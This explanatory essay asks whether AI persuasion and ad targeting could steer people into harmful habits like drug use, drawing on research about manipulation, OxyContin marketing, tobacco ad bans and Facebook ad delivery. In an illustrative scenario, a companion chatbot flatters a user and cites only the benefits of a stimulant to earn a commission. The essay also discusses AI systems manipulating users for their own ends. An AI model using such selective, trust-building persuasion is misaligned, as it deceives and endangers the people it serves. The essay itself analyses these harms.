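# Can AI-driven persuasion and advertising steer populations toward harmful voluntary behaviour such as drug use?

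## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

AI-driven persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It includes software that picks an advertisement for each visitor to a website, and chatbots that fit each reply to what the user has just typed. Much of this persuasion is welcome. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) points out that people willingly sign up for it when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. The narrower question here is whether a system that pursues some goal could lead large numbers of people into a harmful habit, such as drug use, without forcing any of them.

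Suppose a man in his twenties talks most evenings to a companion app, a chatbot that its maker sells as a friend. The maker earns a commission whenever a user buys a certain stimulant. For six weeks the chatbot sends him warm messages, takes his side about his job, and occasionally mentions, truthfully, that many people concentrate better on the drug. It never mentions dependence. In the seventh week he orders some and takes it. It would be odd to describe the decision as simply his own, even though nobody threatened him, he spent his own money, and he could have deleted the app on any evening.

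### Kinds of influence

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour without force. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word in this broad sense, provided the person could at least in theory resist. Persuasion excludes coercion, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes as a forced restriction of the space in which a person decides. For example, a dealer who threatens to beat a debtor unless he carries a package leaves him no acceptable option. The companion app involved no threat, so its influence was persuasion of some kind.

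Rational persuasion gives a person true, relevant reasons to weigh, as when a pharmacist sets out the benefits and risks of a medicine and then waits for an answer. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Following the bioethicist J. S. Blumenthal-Barby, El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish influence that bypasses reason, because the person never becomes aware of it, from influence that counters reason, by stirring an emotion or desire that the person clearly feels but that goes against their own judgement. Deception is manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief.

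Nudging is harder to classify. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the examples of a surgeon who cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate and a cafeteria manager who puts the healthier food at eye level. Some nudges only supply information while others exploit a known bias, and philosophers disagree about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. In the companion app, an order form with a monthly refill already ticked would be a nudge.

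The app did not deceive in the narrow sense, since each of its statements was true, but it mentioned only benefits, and a man who has heard only about benefits may well conclude that the drug is safe. El-Sayed and colleagues list such cherry-picking among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, along with flattery and building trust. Trust fits less neatly on that list because it makes people more receptive to good arguments as well as to tricks. Over a long exchange, an AI can also influence someone in steps too small to notice. Real conversations tend to mix rational persuasion with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

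Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and their disagreement affects whether the app counts as manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The app seems to meet that definition, because the user doesn't know about the commission or the selection of facts. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation is often overt. A guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of teenagers who openly press a friend to smoke. Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and disregards whether the method shows the other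 person any good reason for it.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from a plainer description of manipulation as getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. His more recent theory, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that all manipulation induces a mistake in the target, either a faulty belief or emotion or a choice against the person's own better judgement.

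Suppose the app displayed its commission under every message. Anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would then consider the app much less manipulative, but Klenk would still call it manipulative if its maker picked messages only for their effect on sales.

Careless influence also applies to machines. A goal-directed system selects outputs because they raise a measured quantity, its objective, such as sales, clicks or approval. If the objective counts purchases, it does not measure whether the buyers had good reason to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever raises the target behaviour. Such an algorithm could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person used them, though it lacks a person's intentions. The user's position is much the same however philosophers classify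 such cases. Some would say that manipulation needs no intention, others that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and others that the fault lies with designers who took too little care.

Manipulation can cause process harm, which is the wrong of manipulating someone at all, and outcome harm, which is the damage that follows if the manipulation succeeds. The man with the companion app may suffer process harm in the first week, before he has bought anything. Akbulut and colleagues explain that outcome harm depends on whether the attempt changes his beliefs or behaviour and whether the change goes against his own interests. Honest argument can also lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a person who follows sound advice to eat more healthily and inadvertently develops an eating disorder. They also report a widespread consensus against process harm, but this somewhat overstates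 the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Shlomo Cohen, who holds that manipulation is not even typically bad because so much everyday tact depends on it.

### Whether the choice was voluntary

People call a choice "voluntary" in at least three senses, which often agree but not always. In the first, nobody used force. In the second, the person had adequate information, meaning roughly what a knowledgeable friend with no stake in the matter would have told them. In the third, the person would endorse the choice after reflecting on it and learning how it came about.

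| Case | No force | Adequate information | Endorsement on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companion-app user, who heard only about benefits | Passes | Fails | Unknown until he learns of the commission |
| A teenager who knows the risks of smoking and gives in to friends | Passes | Passes | May well fail |
| A festival-goer who takes a stronger pill than the seller described, and would have taken it anyway | Passes | Fails | Passes |
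| A drinker who enters treatment under a court order and is later glad of it | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Harmful voluntary behaviour is an act that damages the person who does it and that nobody forced on them, whether or not someone manipulated them into it. If manipulation made an act involuntary by definition, no system could ever manipulate people into harmful voluntary behaviour, whatever the evidence showed. Some philosophers support defining voluntariness this way, though not all do. Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, maintains that manipulation typically presupposes a choice by the target rather than removing it. Joel Feinberg, in the same entry, places all such tactics on a spectrum of force from outright compulsion to simple requests, and puts the boundary between forcing people and merely getting them to act somewhere around manipulation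 and persuasion. A choice that is poorly informed, or that the person does not endorse, is still voluntary under this definition, but it is defective.

Addiction complicates all three tests. Craving and withdrawal can pressure a person as strongly as a threat does, although no other person applies the pressure, so the five-hundredth dose may be much less free than the first. Someone can know the published rate of dependence and still have little idea of what craving feels like. Endorsement is hard to judge because the drug changes the person whose reflection is supposed to settle the matter. He may defend the habit while using, regret it in withdrawal, and have a more mixed view ten years later. A system that influenced only the first few choices could therefore bear some responsibility for many later ones that it did not directly influence.

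Some people would also object to calling the behaviour harmful at all. Many adults take drugs, know the risks and think the pleasure worth it. On this view, an outsider who calls their choice a harm and looks for a manipulator behind it is being paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint from Sarah Skwire about George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had described a range of sales practices as manipulative. She replied that they were inferring manipulation from consumers' making choices that they themselves would not have made, and she saw in this a contempt for the decisions of poorer people. Her complaint is fair against anyone who treats drug use as proof of manipulation.

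This objection has less force if harm is judged by the person's own later view. If the man learns what the messages left out and who made money from them, and wishes he had never started, nobody has imposed a value on him. But people who die of an overdose have no later view, and people tend to judge a gamble too harshly after it goes wrong. A system that can change what people want might also change what they later approve of, so a user's contentment would be weak evidence that he was not harmed. The standard works best when the person judges with full information and at some distance from both the drug and the persuader. Where that is impossible, outcomes that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as death or a dependence they cannot end, have to serve as a rough substitute.

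### Where the goal comes from

A harmful campaign of persuasion can start in three ways. A person may misuse the system, as when a drug seller has a chatbot write personal messages to former customers. A company may give the system an ordinary business objective, such as sales or time spent in the app, with harm as an unwanted side effect. Or the system may itself pursue the harm without being told to. Klenk makes a related distinction between technology as a tool used by people or firms and technology as itself the agent of manipulation. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, likewise separates the use of language models to spread political misinformation from the prospect that agentic systems, which act with some independence, might manipulate people for their own ends.

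The companion app serves a business objective. Its maker wants commissions and might sincerely regret an overdose. A user could receive the same six weeks of messages from a malicious operator, or from a system with a harmful goal of its own, and be unable to tell the difference. The source of the goal matters for deciding who is responsible and what evidence would settle that.

Akbulut and colleagues built part of this distinction into their experiments. In two conditions, they gave the model a covert goal. In one, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation but otherwise left the tactics open. Comparing the two indicates how much the model manipulates without being asked to. But the experimenters supplied the goal in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model would adopt a harmful goal unprompted.

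### From exposure to a harmed population

For persuasion to damage a population, several things have to happen in turn:

1. **Exposure.** People encounter the messages.
2. **Belief.** Some of them come to think something new, for instance that a drug is safe or that most of their friends use it.
3. **Choice.** Some of those people act on the belief, which means finding the drug, paying for it and taking it.
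4. **Repeated behaviour.** A single use becomes a habit.
5. **Harm.** The habit leads to dependence, illness or overdose.
6. **Spread.** The behaviour becomes common, because the system reaches very many people or because users introduce the drug to others.

People drop out at every link. In an invented example, a system reaches a million people and changes the beliefs of 10% of them. If 5% of that group try the drug as a result, and a fifth of those continue, the system has produced 1,000 regular users. An experiment that finds a large change in belief has therefore measured only one link. A small effect at a later link can still matter a great deal when many people are exposed, and Akbulut and colleagues raise the possibility that minor harm to individuals adds up to serious harm to a society. The order can also vary, since someone may try a drug on impulse and form the favourable belief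 afterwards.

An older debate about advertising concerned these same links. Both sides accepted that people were exposed to advertising, but they disagreed about how much effect it had. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared a person targeted by advertising to a man whom demons give a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Phillips assembled a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising does manipulate consumers, but that its critics vastly overestimate its power over them.

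### How researchers measure an effect

Beliefs change for many reasons, so comparing the same people before and after a message is not enough to measure its effect. In the standard design, researchers randomly assign people to receive the message or to a control group that does not. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways the researchers never considered. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups. Suppose that agreement with the statement "this drug is safe", on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 30 to 42 among people who talked to a chatbot and from 30 to 35 in the control group. The effect is 7 points, because agreement would have risen 5 points without the chatbot. For behaviour, researchers usually measure the effect in percentage points. If 3% of the group that received the message and 2% of the control group try the drug, the effect is one percentage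 point.

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated a belief on a 0–100 scale, then either talked with a model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards of fixed information, with both the conversation and the cards favouring one side. The difference between the groups therefore measures what conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is a stricter comparison than conversation against nothing. Afterwards, tasks tested whether participants would commit themselves, first in principle and then with money. The researchers counted manipulative tactics in the model's messages separately, because a good argument can also change a person's mind.

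Experiments of this sort cannot test whether persuasion leads to lasting drug use and its consequences, because it would be indefensible to persuade volunteers into an addiction. Akbulut and colleagues accept only mild stand-ins for harm for this reason. To study the lasting effects, researchers have to observe what people do outside the laboratory, and they often express the result as an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. If 30 out of 1,000 people who saw an advertisement start using a drug, their odds are 30/970, or about 0.031. If 20 out of 1,000 who did not see it start, their odds are 20/980, or about 0.020. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.52. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

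For rare outcomes, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two proportions, which here is 1.5. For common outcomes, it is higher. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have the outcome, the odds ratio is 2.25, although people in the first group are 1.5 times as likely to have it. An odds ratio from an observational study also does not establish a cause. Young people who are already curious about a drug may seek out advertising for it, and the odds ratio would then exceed 1 even if the advertising had influenced no one. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them.

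## What advertising did to drug use before AI

Ordinary marketing has raised harmful drug use across a whole population at least once. In 1996 the American company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a strong prescription painkiller, and spent more on promoting it than any company had spent on an opioid before. States where Purdue could promote it freely later had far more overdose deaths than they probably would have had otherwise. Weaker evidence suggests that tobacco advertising draws young people into smoking. But the US government spent over a billion dollars on advertisements warning teenagers off drugs, with no measurable benefit, and most television advertising for everyday products has little effect on sales.

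### How Purdue sold OxyContin

OxyContin is a slow-release form of oxycodone, a drug similar to morphine, and each tablet contains enough for twelve hours of pain relief. Crushing or dissolving a tablet released the whole dose at once and produced an intense high. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how Purdue marketed the drug to primary care doctors for long-term non-cancer pain, a market that opioid makers had barely entered.

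Purdue's sales pitch for OxyContin depended on the false claim that the drug was safer than other opioids and had little potential for abuse. The original label, approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stated that the drug's slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability." Purdue's marketing material also claimed that far fewer than one in a hundred users became addicted, relying heavily on a 100-word letter to the editor of a medical journal. Patients who took the tablets on a doctor's advice therefore did so voluntarily but without adequate information, which their doctors often lacked too.

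Purdue made this case mostly through sales representatives who visited doctors at work, a practice known as detailing. According to *Harmful Marketing*, a 2025 review of how companies promote damaging products, Purdue increased its sales force from 318 to 671 and its list of doctors from 33,000 to 94,000. Representatives earned an average salary of $55,000, plus annual sales bonuses of between $15,000 and $240,000. Purdue also funded doctors, particularly those who had done research on opioids, to speak at medical conferences in favour of prescribing them, so doctors in the audience would have heard the message from a respected colleague.

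To sell OxyContin, Purdue ranked doctors by their past prescriptions and sent representatives mainly to the top 10% to 30%, much as an ad delivery system now automatically ranks people by their predicted response. The visits led doctors to prescribe more, which brought them more visits. OxyContin's revenue rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. In 2007 Purdue paid over $600 million in fines for misleading advertising.

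### States that deterred the sales force

Sales and deaths rose in the same years, but that alone does not show that the marketing caused any of the deaths. Doctors were also adopting guidelines for more aggressive pain treatment, and economic conditions were worsening in parts of the country. Because Purdue launched the drug nationwide, researchers had no obvious control group.

In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write prescriptions for drugs such as OxyContin on a special form with three copies, one for the doctor, one for the pharmacy and one for a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the thought of officials questioning their judgement. When Purdue ran focus groups before launching OxyContin, doctors in these "triplicate" states showed little interest in the drug, and the resulting report advised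 the company to promote it only in other states. Alpert and colleagues learned about the focus groups and the report from internal documents that courts had recently unsealed.

The study uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how much an outcome changed in two groups. For example, if annual overdose deaths rose by 6 per 100,000 people in one group of states and by 2 in the other, the estimated effect would be 4 per 100,000. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have followed similar trends without the event under study. Before OxyContin's launch in 1996, the triplicate states had higher overdose death rates than the other states, but the two groups' trends were similar. By 2000, distributors were supplying more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in the other states, and within a few years of the launch those states also had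 the higher death rates.

Alpert and colleagues estimate the extra deaths in the states without triplicate forms as follows:

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people per year | Increase over the rate expected with triplicate forms |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

From 1996 to 2017, these states averaged 12.3 overdose deaths per 100,000 people per year. The study estimates that if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived, they would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths overall and 45% fewer involving opioids.

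The gap kept growing after 2010, when Purdue replaced the original OxyContin tablet with one that was harder to abuse. Many users turned to heroin, and dealers later mixed fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, into the heroin supply. Deaths from both drugs rose faster in states that had been more exposed to OxyContin.

Several checks make coincidence unlikely. Hydrocodone, another common opioid, was mostly exempt from the triplicate rule, and its distribution per person was nearly identical in the two groups of states. If economic despair had driven the whole difference, suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease should have followed the same pattern, but they did not. Alpert and colleagues also tried every combination of five other states, and none had such slow growth in overdose deaths in all three periods.

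Separating the effect of the marketing from that of the rule itself is harder. Triplicate forms might have saved lives by keeping Purdue's representatives away or by making doctors cautious. To test this, Alpert and colleagues looked at Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped their triplicate programmes in 1994. Doctors there still prescribed little oxycodone in 1995, yet after OxyContin's launch overdose deaths rose almost exactly as they did in states that had never had the forms. Cautious habits that outlasted the rule evidently gave little protection. The gap between the five triplicate states and the others also persisted after all five had abandoned their forms by 2004. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing was the main reason for the lasting difference.

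That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Doctors in Indiana and Michigan had both sales visits and no triplicate forms when OxyContin arrived, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the marketing from the effect of having no forms. Doctors in the triplicate states may have got used to avoiding the drug while the forms were in force, and continued to avoid it afterwards. The researchers also had no figures for Purdue's marketing in each state at the launch. In data from 2013 to 2016, the states without triplicate forms received 44% to 71% more OxyContin payments to doctors per person. These data show that marketing differed in those years, but only suggest that it also differed earlier.

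The study also estimates that OxyContin accounts for 79% of the national rise in the overdose death rate since 1996. This figure is less reliable than the others because it extrapolates to a country without OxyContin, and even the triplicate states had some. None of the estimates includes the benefit to patients whose pain the drug relieved.

### Payments to doctors, county by county

Hadland, Rivera-Aguirre and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Pharmaceutical Industry Marketing of Opioid Products With Mortality*, studied a later period and used a direct record of marketing, which the state comparison lacked. US law requires drug companies to report the meals, travel, speaking fees and other payments they give to doctors. Between August 2013 and December 2015, companies made 434,754 opioid-marketing payments to 67,507 doctors in 2,208 counties. These payments were worth $39.7 million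 in total, an average of about $91 each. The researchers compared each county's payments with its deaths from prescription opioid overdoses a year later, adjusting for age, income, unemployment, education and other characteristics.

Counties with more marketing had higher death rates. For each additional standard deviation, a measure of how far counties typically lie from the average, the death rate was 18% higher when marketing was measured by the number of payments per person, 12% higher when measured by the number of doctors paid, and 9% higher when measured by the amount of money. Hadland and colleagues suggest that frequent small contacts, most of them meals, may have more influence than a few large payments. If so, a rule like New Jersey's, which limits a doctor to $10,000 a year from industry, would leave most of the influence in place.

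The county study is much weaker evidence of causation than the state comparison. Drug companies choose where to send their representatives, and Purdue's policy was to send them where doctors already prescribed heavily. Those places might have had more deaths even without the visits. The one-year delay between payments and deaths helps only partly, since a county with many overdoses in one year will usually have many in the next. Hadland and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out reverse causation. The state comparison avoids much of this problem because legislatures had adopted the triplicate rules years before OxyContin existed.

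Another result fits the causal explanation rather poorly. Counties with more payments had more prescriptions, about 11 more per 100 people for each standard deviation in the number of payments, compared with an average of 90. If payments led to deaths by way of prescriptions, differences in prescribing should account for much of the link between payments and deaths. They accounted for only 3% to 26% of it, depending on the measure of marketing. The true share may be higher, because a count of prescriptions doesn't show how strong the drugs were or how many went to people who did not need them. Alternatively, marketing and deaths may both have been high in the same counties for reasons the researchers did not measure.

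### Tobacco advertising and its bans

Tobacco is a closer parallel than opioids to an AI system that talks to users, because tobacco companies advertise directly to the people who will smoke, while opioid companies mainly had to persuade doctors. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an advocacy group, summarises the main research in a fact sheet. A 2011 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, covered 19 studies of more than 29,000 young people aged 8 to 18 and concluded that tobacco advertising and promotion make adolescents more likely to start smoking. The studies followed the same people over time, so they could establish that exposure came before smoking. The US Surgeon General went further in 2012, calling the relationship causal. A 2016 analysis of advertising in shops found that frequently exposed adolescents had 1.6 times the odds of having tried smoking.

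One-off surveys produce similar numbers but are less informative. In Indonesia, *Tobacco advertising, promotion, sponsorship and youth smoking behavior* found that adolescents who had encountered more than one tobacco promotion had 1.67 times the odds of being smokers. Some of this association probably arises because teenagers who already smoke are more likely to notice promotions.

Advertising bans offer a better test, because a ban changes the exposure of a whole country regardless of which teenagers are curious about cigarettes. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 studies and found that bans were associated with 20% lower odds of being a current smoker (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.95). If 25% of people would otherwise smoke, an odds ratio of 0.80 brings the share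 down to about 21%. Bans were also associated with a 37% lower risk of starting to smoke, with a plausible range of 18% to 52%, but had no clear association with quitting.

The contrast between starting and quitting makes sense if advertising mainly leads people to start smoking and nicotine dependence then keeps them smoking. But the contrast is tentative, because only three studies measured quitting. *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions* (Akter, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a larger analysis, found that anti-smoking campaigns, health warnings and higher taxes were the most effective at helping people quit.

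The 20% and 37% are rough estimates. Results differed among the studies of current smoking far more than chance would explain, so the pooled figure averages over bans with very different results. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal the review appeared in, notes that most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group, and that 12 had a moderate risk of bias and 3 a high risk. A government that bans advertising may also raise taxes or restrict smoking in public at about the same time, and the ban's estimated effect would then include the effects of those measures.

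Most of the studies also examined partial bans, which allow some forms of promotion to continue, but Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Comprehensive Bans on Tobacco Advertising, Promotion, and Sponsorship Effectively Decreases Tobacco Use* (2026) presents the same two figures as the effect of comprehensive bans. Saad and colleagues think comprehensive bans would probably do more, but their data do not establish this. Few countries could supply the evidence, because only 17 of the 182 parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty have comprehensive bans, and 37 have no ban at all.

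Advertising may work partly by changing what young people think is normal. Tobacco in Australia, an online reference work, cites research on a British law that banned cigarette advertising on billboards, in cinemas and in print. The researchers concluded that such restrictions can reduce adolescents' intention to smoke by making smoking seem less common and less acceptable. If so, widespread advertising can influence even teenagers who ignore its claims about the product.

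These estimates apply to tobacco. Alcohol, e-cigarettes and cannabis differ from cigarettes in price, legal status and how addictive they are, so advertising may have a larger or smaller effect on their use. A ban on billboards and print advertising would also do little to reduce promotion through social media.

### A billion-dollar campaign against drugs

If advertising could reliably change drug use, it should also be able to reduce it. The US National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign tested this by trying to stop young people from starting drugs and to get those who used them to cut down. Congress gave the White House drug-policy office more than $1.2 billion for the campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress.

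Robert Hornik and colleagues worked with the research company Westat to evaluate the campaign. They surveyed young people aged 9 to 18 in their homes, in four rounds between 1999 and 2004, with 8,117 participants in the first round and 5,126 in the last. They tested whether those who had seen more of the advertisements were less likely to later use marijuana or intend to use it. Most of the analyses showed no effect. The GAO reviewed the evaluation and judged it credible evidence that the campaign had not reduced drug use among young people.

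In one round of the survey, young people who had seen more of the anti-drug advertisements were more likely to start using marijuana, according to the GAO passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*. The same was true over the whole campaign for some groups, including girls and children aged about 12½ to 13. Exposure made no difference to whether existing users quit.

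Hornik and colleagues, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, suggest this may have happened because the advertisements changed young people's beliefs about how many of their peers used marijuana. A thirteen-year-old who sees many warnings about the drug could reasonably conclude that many other thirteen-year-olds are smoking it. This would be the opposite of the effect of the British tobacco advertising ban, which made smoking seem less normal by removing it from view.

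The harmful effect is much less certain than the lack of benefit. Evaluators who examine many groups over several rounds will find some unfavourable results by chance. The campaign also reached young people all over the country, so the evaluators had no unexposed group and had to compare those who remembered more advertisements with those who remembered fewer. Young people already drawn to marijuana may remember more of them.

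In surveys, more non-users said in 2004 than in 2002 that they would definitely not try marijuana in the next year, but the evaluation, as quoted by Drug Policy Facts, found no evidence that the campaign had caused this change. Youth Today reported that the drug-policy office nonetheless began presenting other surveys, which showed falling drug use, as evidence that its campaign had worked. Those surveys tracked a national trend without a control group, so they could not show that the campaign caused the decline.

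Later campaigns did better. The drug-policy office rebranded its campaign, and Slater and colleagues, quoted in Drug War Facts' *Evaluation of Revamped Media Campaign*, found that exposure to the new version predicted lower uptake of marijuana. Its advertisements linked staying off the drug with independence and personal ambitions. The FDA tested messages and draft advertisements on young people before it launched The Real Cost, an anti-smoking campaign. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that this campaign prevented about 348,000 Americans aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. Both findings are correlational, like the disappointing results for the earlier campaign, but they suggest that the message matters as well as the budget, and that testing may catch a counterproductive message before millions of people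 see it.

### Why a small push sometimes has large effects

Commercial advertising usually has small effects as well. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands. They measured elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.02, a company that bought 10% more advertising would sell only 0.2% more. Their estimates were substantially smaller than those in earlier research, and for a sizable share of brands they were negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80% of brands, the last dollar spent on advertising returned less than a dollar. Only a third made a profit on their television advertising as a whole.

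Advertising that loses money can still have some effect. In *Generalizable and Robust TV Advertising Effects*, the working paper behind the article, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2020) report that many brands did better with their advertising than they would have without it. But television campaigns usually don't transform demand for a product.

Nothing in these results conflicts with the history of OxyContin. Purdue's marketing worked through several amplifiers that an advertisement for shampoo lacks.

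A company needs to persuade only a few people if each of them decides for many others. A doctor who believes a sales representative, for example, may prescribe the drug to dozens of patients, most of whom never see any marketing. These patients trust the doctor, who has no obvious reason to mislead them, so they have less cause to be suspicious than they would with a television commercial.

Even when persuasion changes what people believe, they often don't act on the belief because acting takes effort. A prescription removes most of that effort by giving the patient legal access to the drug through a pharmacy. Someone whom marketing made curious about an illegal drug would still have to find a dealer. The triplicate forms made the drug harder to get by making it more troublesome to prescribe.

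Insurance and public health programmes cover much of the price of many prescriptions, and Purdue also distributed coupons. Alpert and colleagues cite research by Powell and others which found that wider access to opioids through Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, led to more overdose deaths and to more of the drugs reaching people without a prescription.

Someone who becomes dependent on an opioid keeps taking it without further advertising, and may move to another drug if the first becomes hard to get. Deaths can follow years later. Alpert and colleagues cite a study of people who injected drugs in which the median time from first injection to death was 7.7 years. A sales visit in 1997 could therefore contribute to a fentanyl death in 2015, long after the patient had stopped taking OxyContin.

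The early sales figures are consistent with amplification of this kind. Between 1996 and 2001, Purdue doubled its sales force and tripled its marketing spending, while annual OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 to 7.2 million, nearly 23 times as many. Much of that growth would have happened anyway, as it does with any successful new drug that starts from almost nothing. But it was far more than the elasticity of an established household brand would predict.

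Advertising also had more effect when the product was new to its audience. People already have an opinion of a familiar soft drink, so they learn little from another commercial for it. Doctors had no experience of OxyContin in 1996, so a false claim about its safety could shape their whole opinion of it. Many adolescents who see tobacco advertising are in a similar position because they have not yet decided whether to smoke. This may partly explain why advertising bans seem to affect starting more than quitting.

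An average across 288 brands is therefore a poor guide to advertising for a new and addictive product that doctors prescribe and insurers pay for. The opioid figures are an equally poor guide to persuasion without those advantages. Someone promoting an illegal stimulant could benefit from dependence among regular users, but would have no doctors to recommend it or pharmacies to supply it.

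## Algorithms that choose which advertisement or post each person sees

An ad delivery system is the software that selects which advertisements each person sees on a website or social media app. Like Purdue's ranking of doctors, it directs messages to the people most likely to respond. It can concentrate a harmful ad on the people least able to resist it, even if the advertiser didn't target them. Researchers have measured skewed delivery on Facebook, but they have not shown that it led anyone to gamble more or take more drugs. Recommendation software might also change what people want, but the demonstrations are mostly simulations, along with experiments in which people played simple games for small sums.

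### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram, both owned by Meta, first chooses the outcome it wants, such as a click or a purchase. It then sets a budget and decides which users are eligible to see the ad, from a narrow group to every adult in the country. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) calls this choice of users targeting and distinguishes it from delivery, in which the platform picks which eligible users see the ad.

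Delivery works through an auction. When a slot comes free in someone's feed, the software estimates how likely that person is to do what each competing advertiser wants. If the advertiser wants purchases, according to Jon Loomer (2025), who writes for people who advertise on Meta, the signals include past purchases, items added to an online cart and time spent on product pages. The estimate then enters a formula, which Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a vendor's guide, gives roughly as:

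total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The ad with the highest total value wins the slot. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 for a sale and has a 3% chance of getting it, while another bids $20 and has a 1% chance. The first bid is worth 30 cents and the second 20 cents, so the lower bidder wins if both ads have the same quality score.

In an invented example, a betting company bids $50 for each deposit and makes all 100,000 adults in a city eligible. Of these, 90,000 rarely gamble, 8,000 gamble now and then, and 2,000 have a gambling problem and are trying to stop. Nobody has labelled the 2,000, but they have made many deposits before and still look at betting pages late at night, and people with that history often deposit again. Everyone has ten advertising slots that day, and most rival ads are worth between 10 and 40 cents a slot. The auctions might then turn out like this:

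| Group | Estimated chance of a deposit per viewing | Value of the bid per viewing | Slots won | Viewings | Expected deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 who rarely gamble | 0.02% | $0.01 | 0.5% | 4,500 | 1 |
| 8,000 who gamble now and then | 0.2% | $0.10 | 10% | 8,000 | 16 |
| 2,000 trying to stop | 1% | $0.50 | 90% | 18,000 | 180 |

People trying to stop gambling make up 2% of the city but account for 59% of the ad views and 91% of the deposits. The algorithm shows them the ad so often because its objective treats a relapse and a weekend bet for fun as the same outcome. The betting company did not ask to reach them, and no engineer wrote a rule to find them. A vape seller that paid for ads per purchase could likewise reach people who had just quit nicotine.

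The ad may have caused far fewer than the 180 deposits made by people trying to stop, because the system estimates who will deposit rather than whom the ad will persuade. If 150 of those deposits would have happened anyway, the ad caused 30.

*Do AI systems Allow Online Advertisers to Control Others?* (Douglas and De Marco, 2024) uses AI-targeted ads to explore the grey area between subliminal advertising, which seems wrong, and accurate, balanced information, which seems fine. The betting ad belongs in that grey area because every word of it might be true, and any unfairness lies in who sees it. It fits Klenk's account of manipulation as careless influence fairly well, since nobody checked whether the viewers had good reason to bet.

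### What Facebook users saw

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019) demonstrated that Facebook could show an ad disproportionately to some demographic groups even when the advertiser had chosen a highly inclusive audience. Both the advertiser's budget and the ad's content contributed to the skew.

That research used ads the researchers had created. Ali and colleagues studied ads from ordinary advertisers, including dubious ones. They recruited a panel of American Facebook users and installed a browser extension that recorded each ad in their desktop feeds for three months, between November 2021 and September 2022. The 132 active participants supplied most of the 88,509 different ads collected. Human raters categorised 32,587 of these, and the participants answered monthly surveys about ads they had seen.

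Facebook showed some of them ads for things that its rules appeared to ban, including tobacco, drugs, unsafe dietary supplements and weapons. These made up 0.84% of the ads that were classified. Another 2.1% were for legal but sensitive non-financial products, such as online slot machines, alcohol and weight-loss programmes. Ads for drugs or for gambling were therefore rarer still, and the "drugs" were not necessarily illegal.

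Participants disliked half of the apparently banned ads they rated, compared with 29% of ads for everyday products. The auction's quality score evidently did not keep all unwelcome ads out of their feeds.

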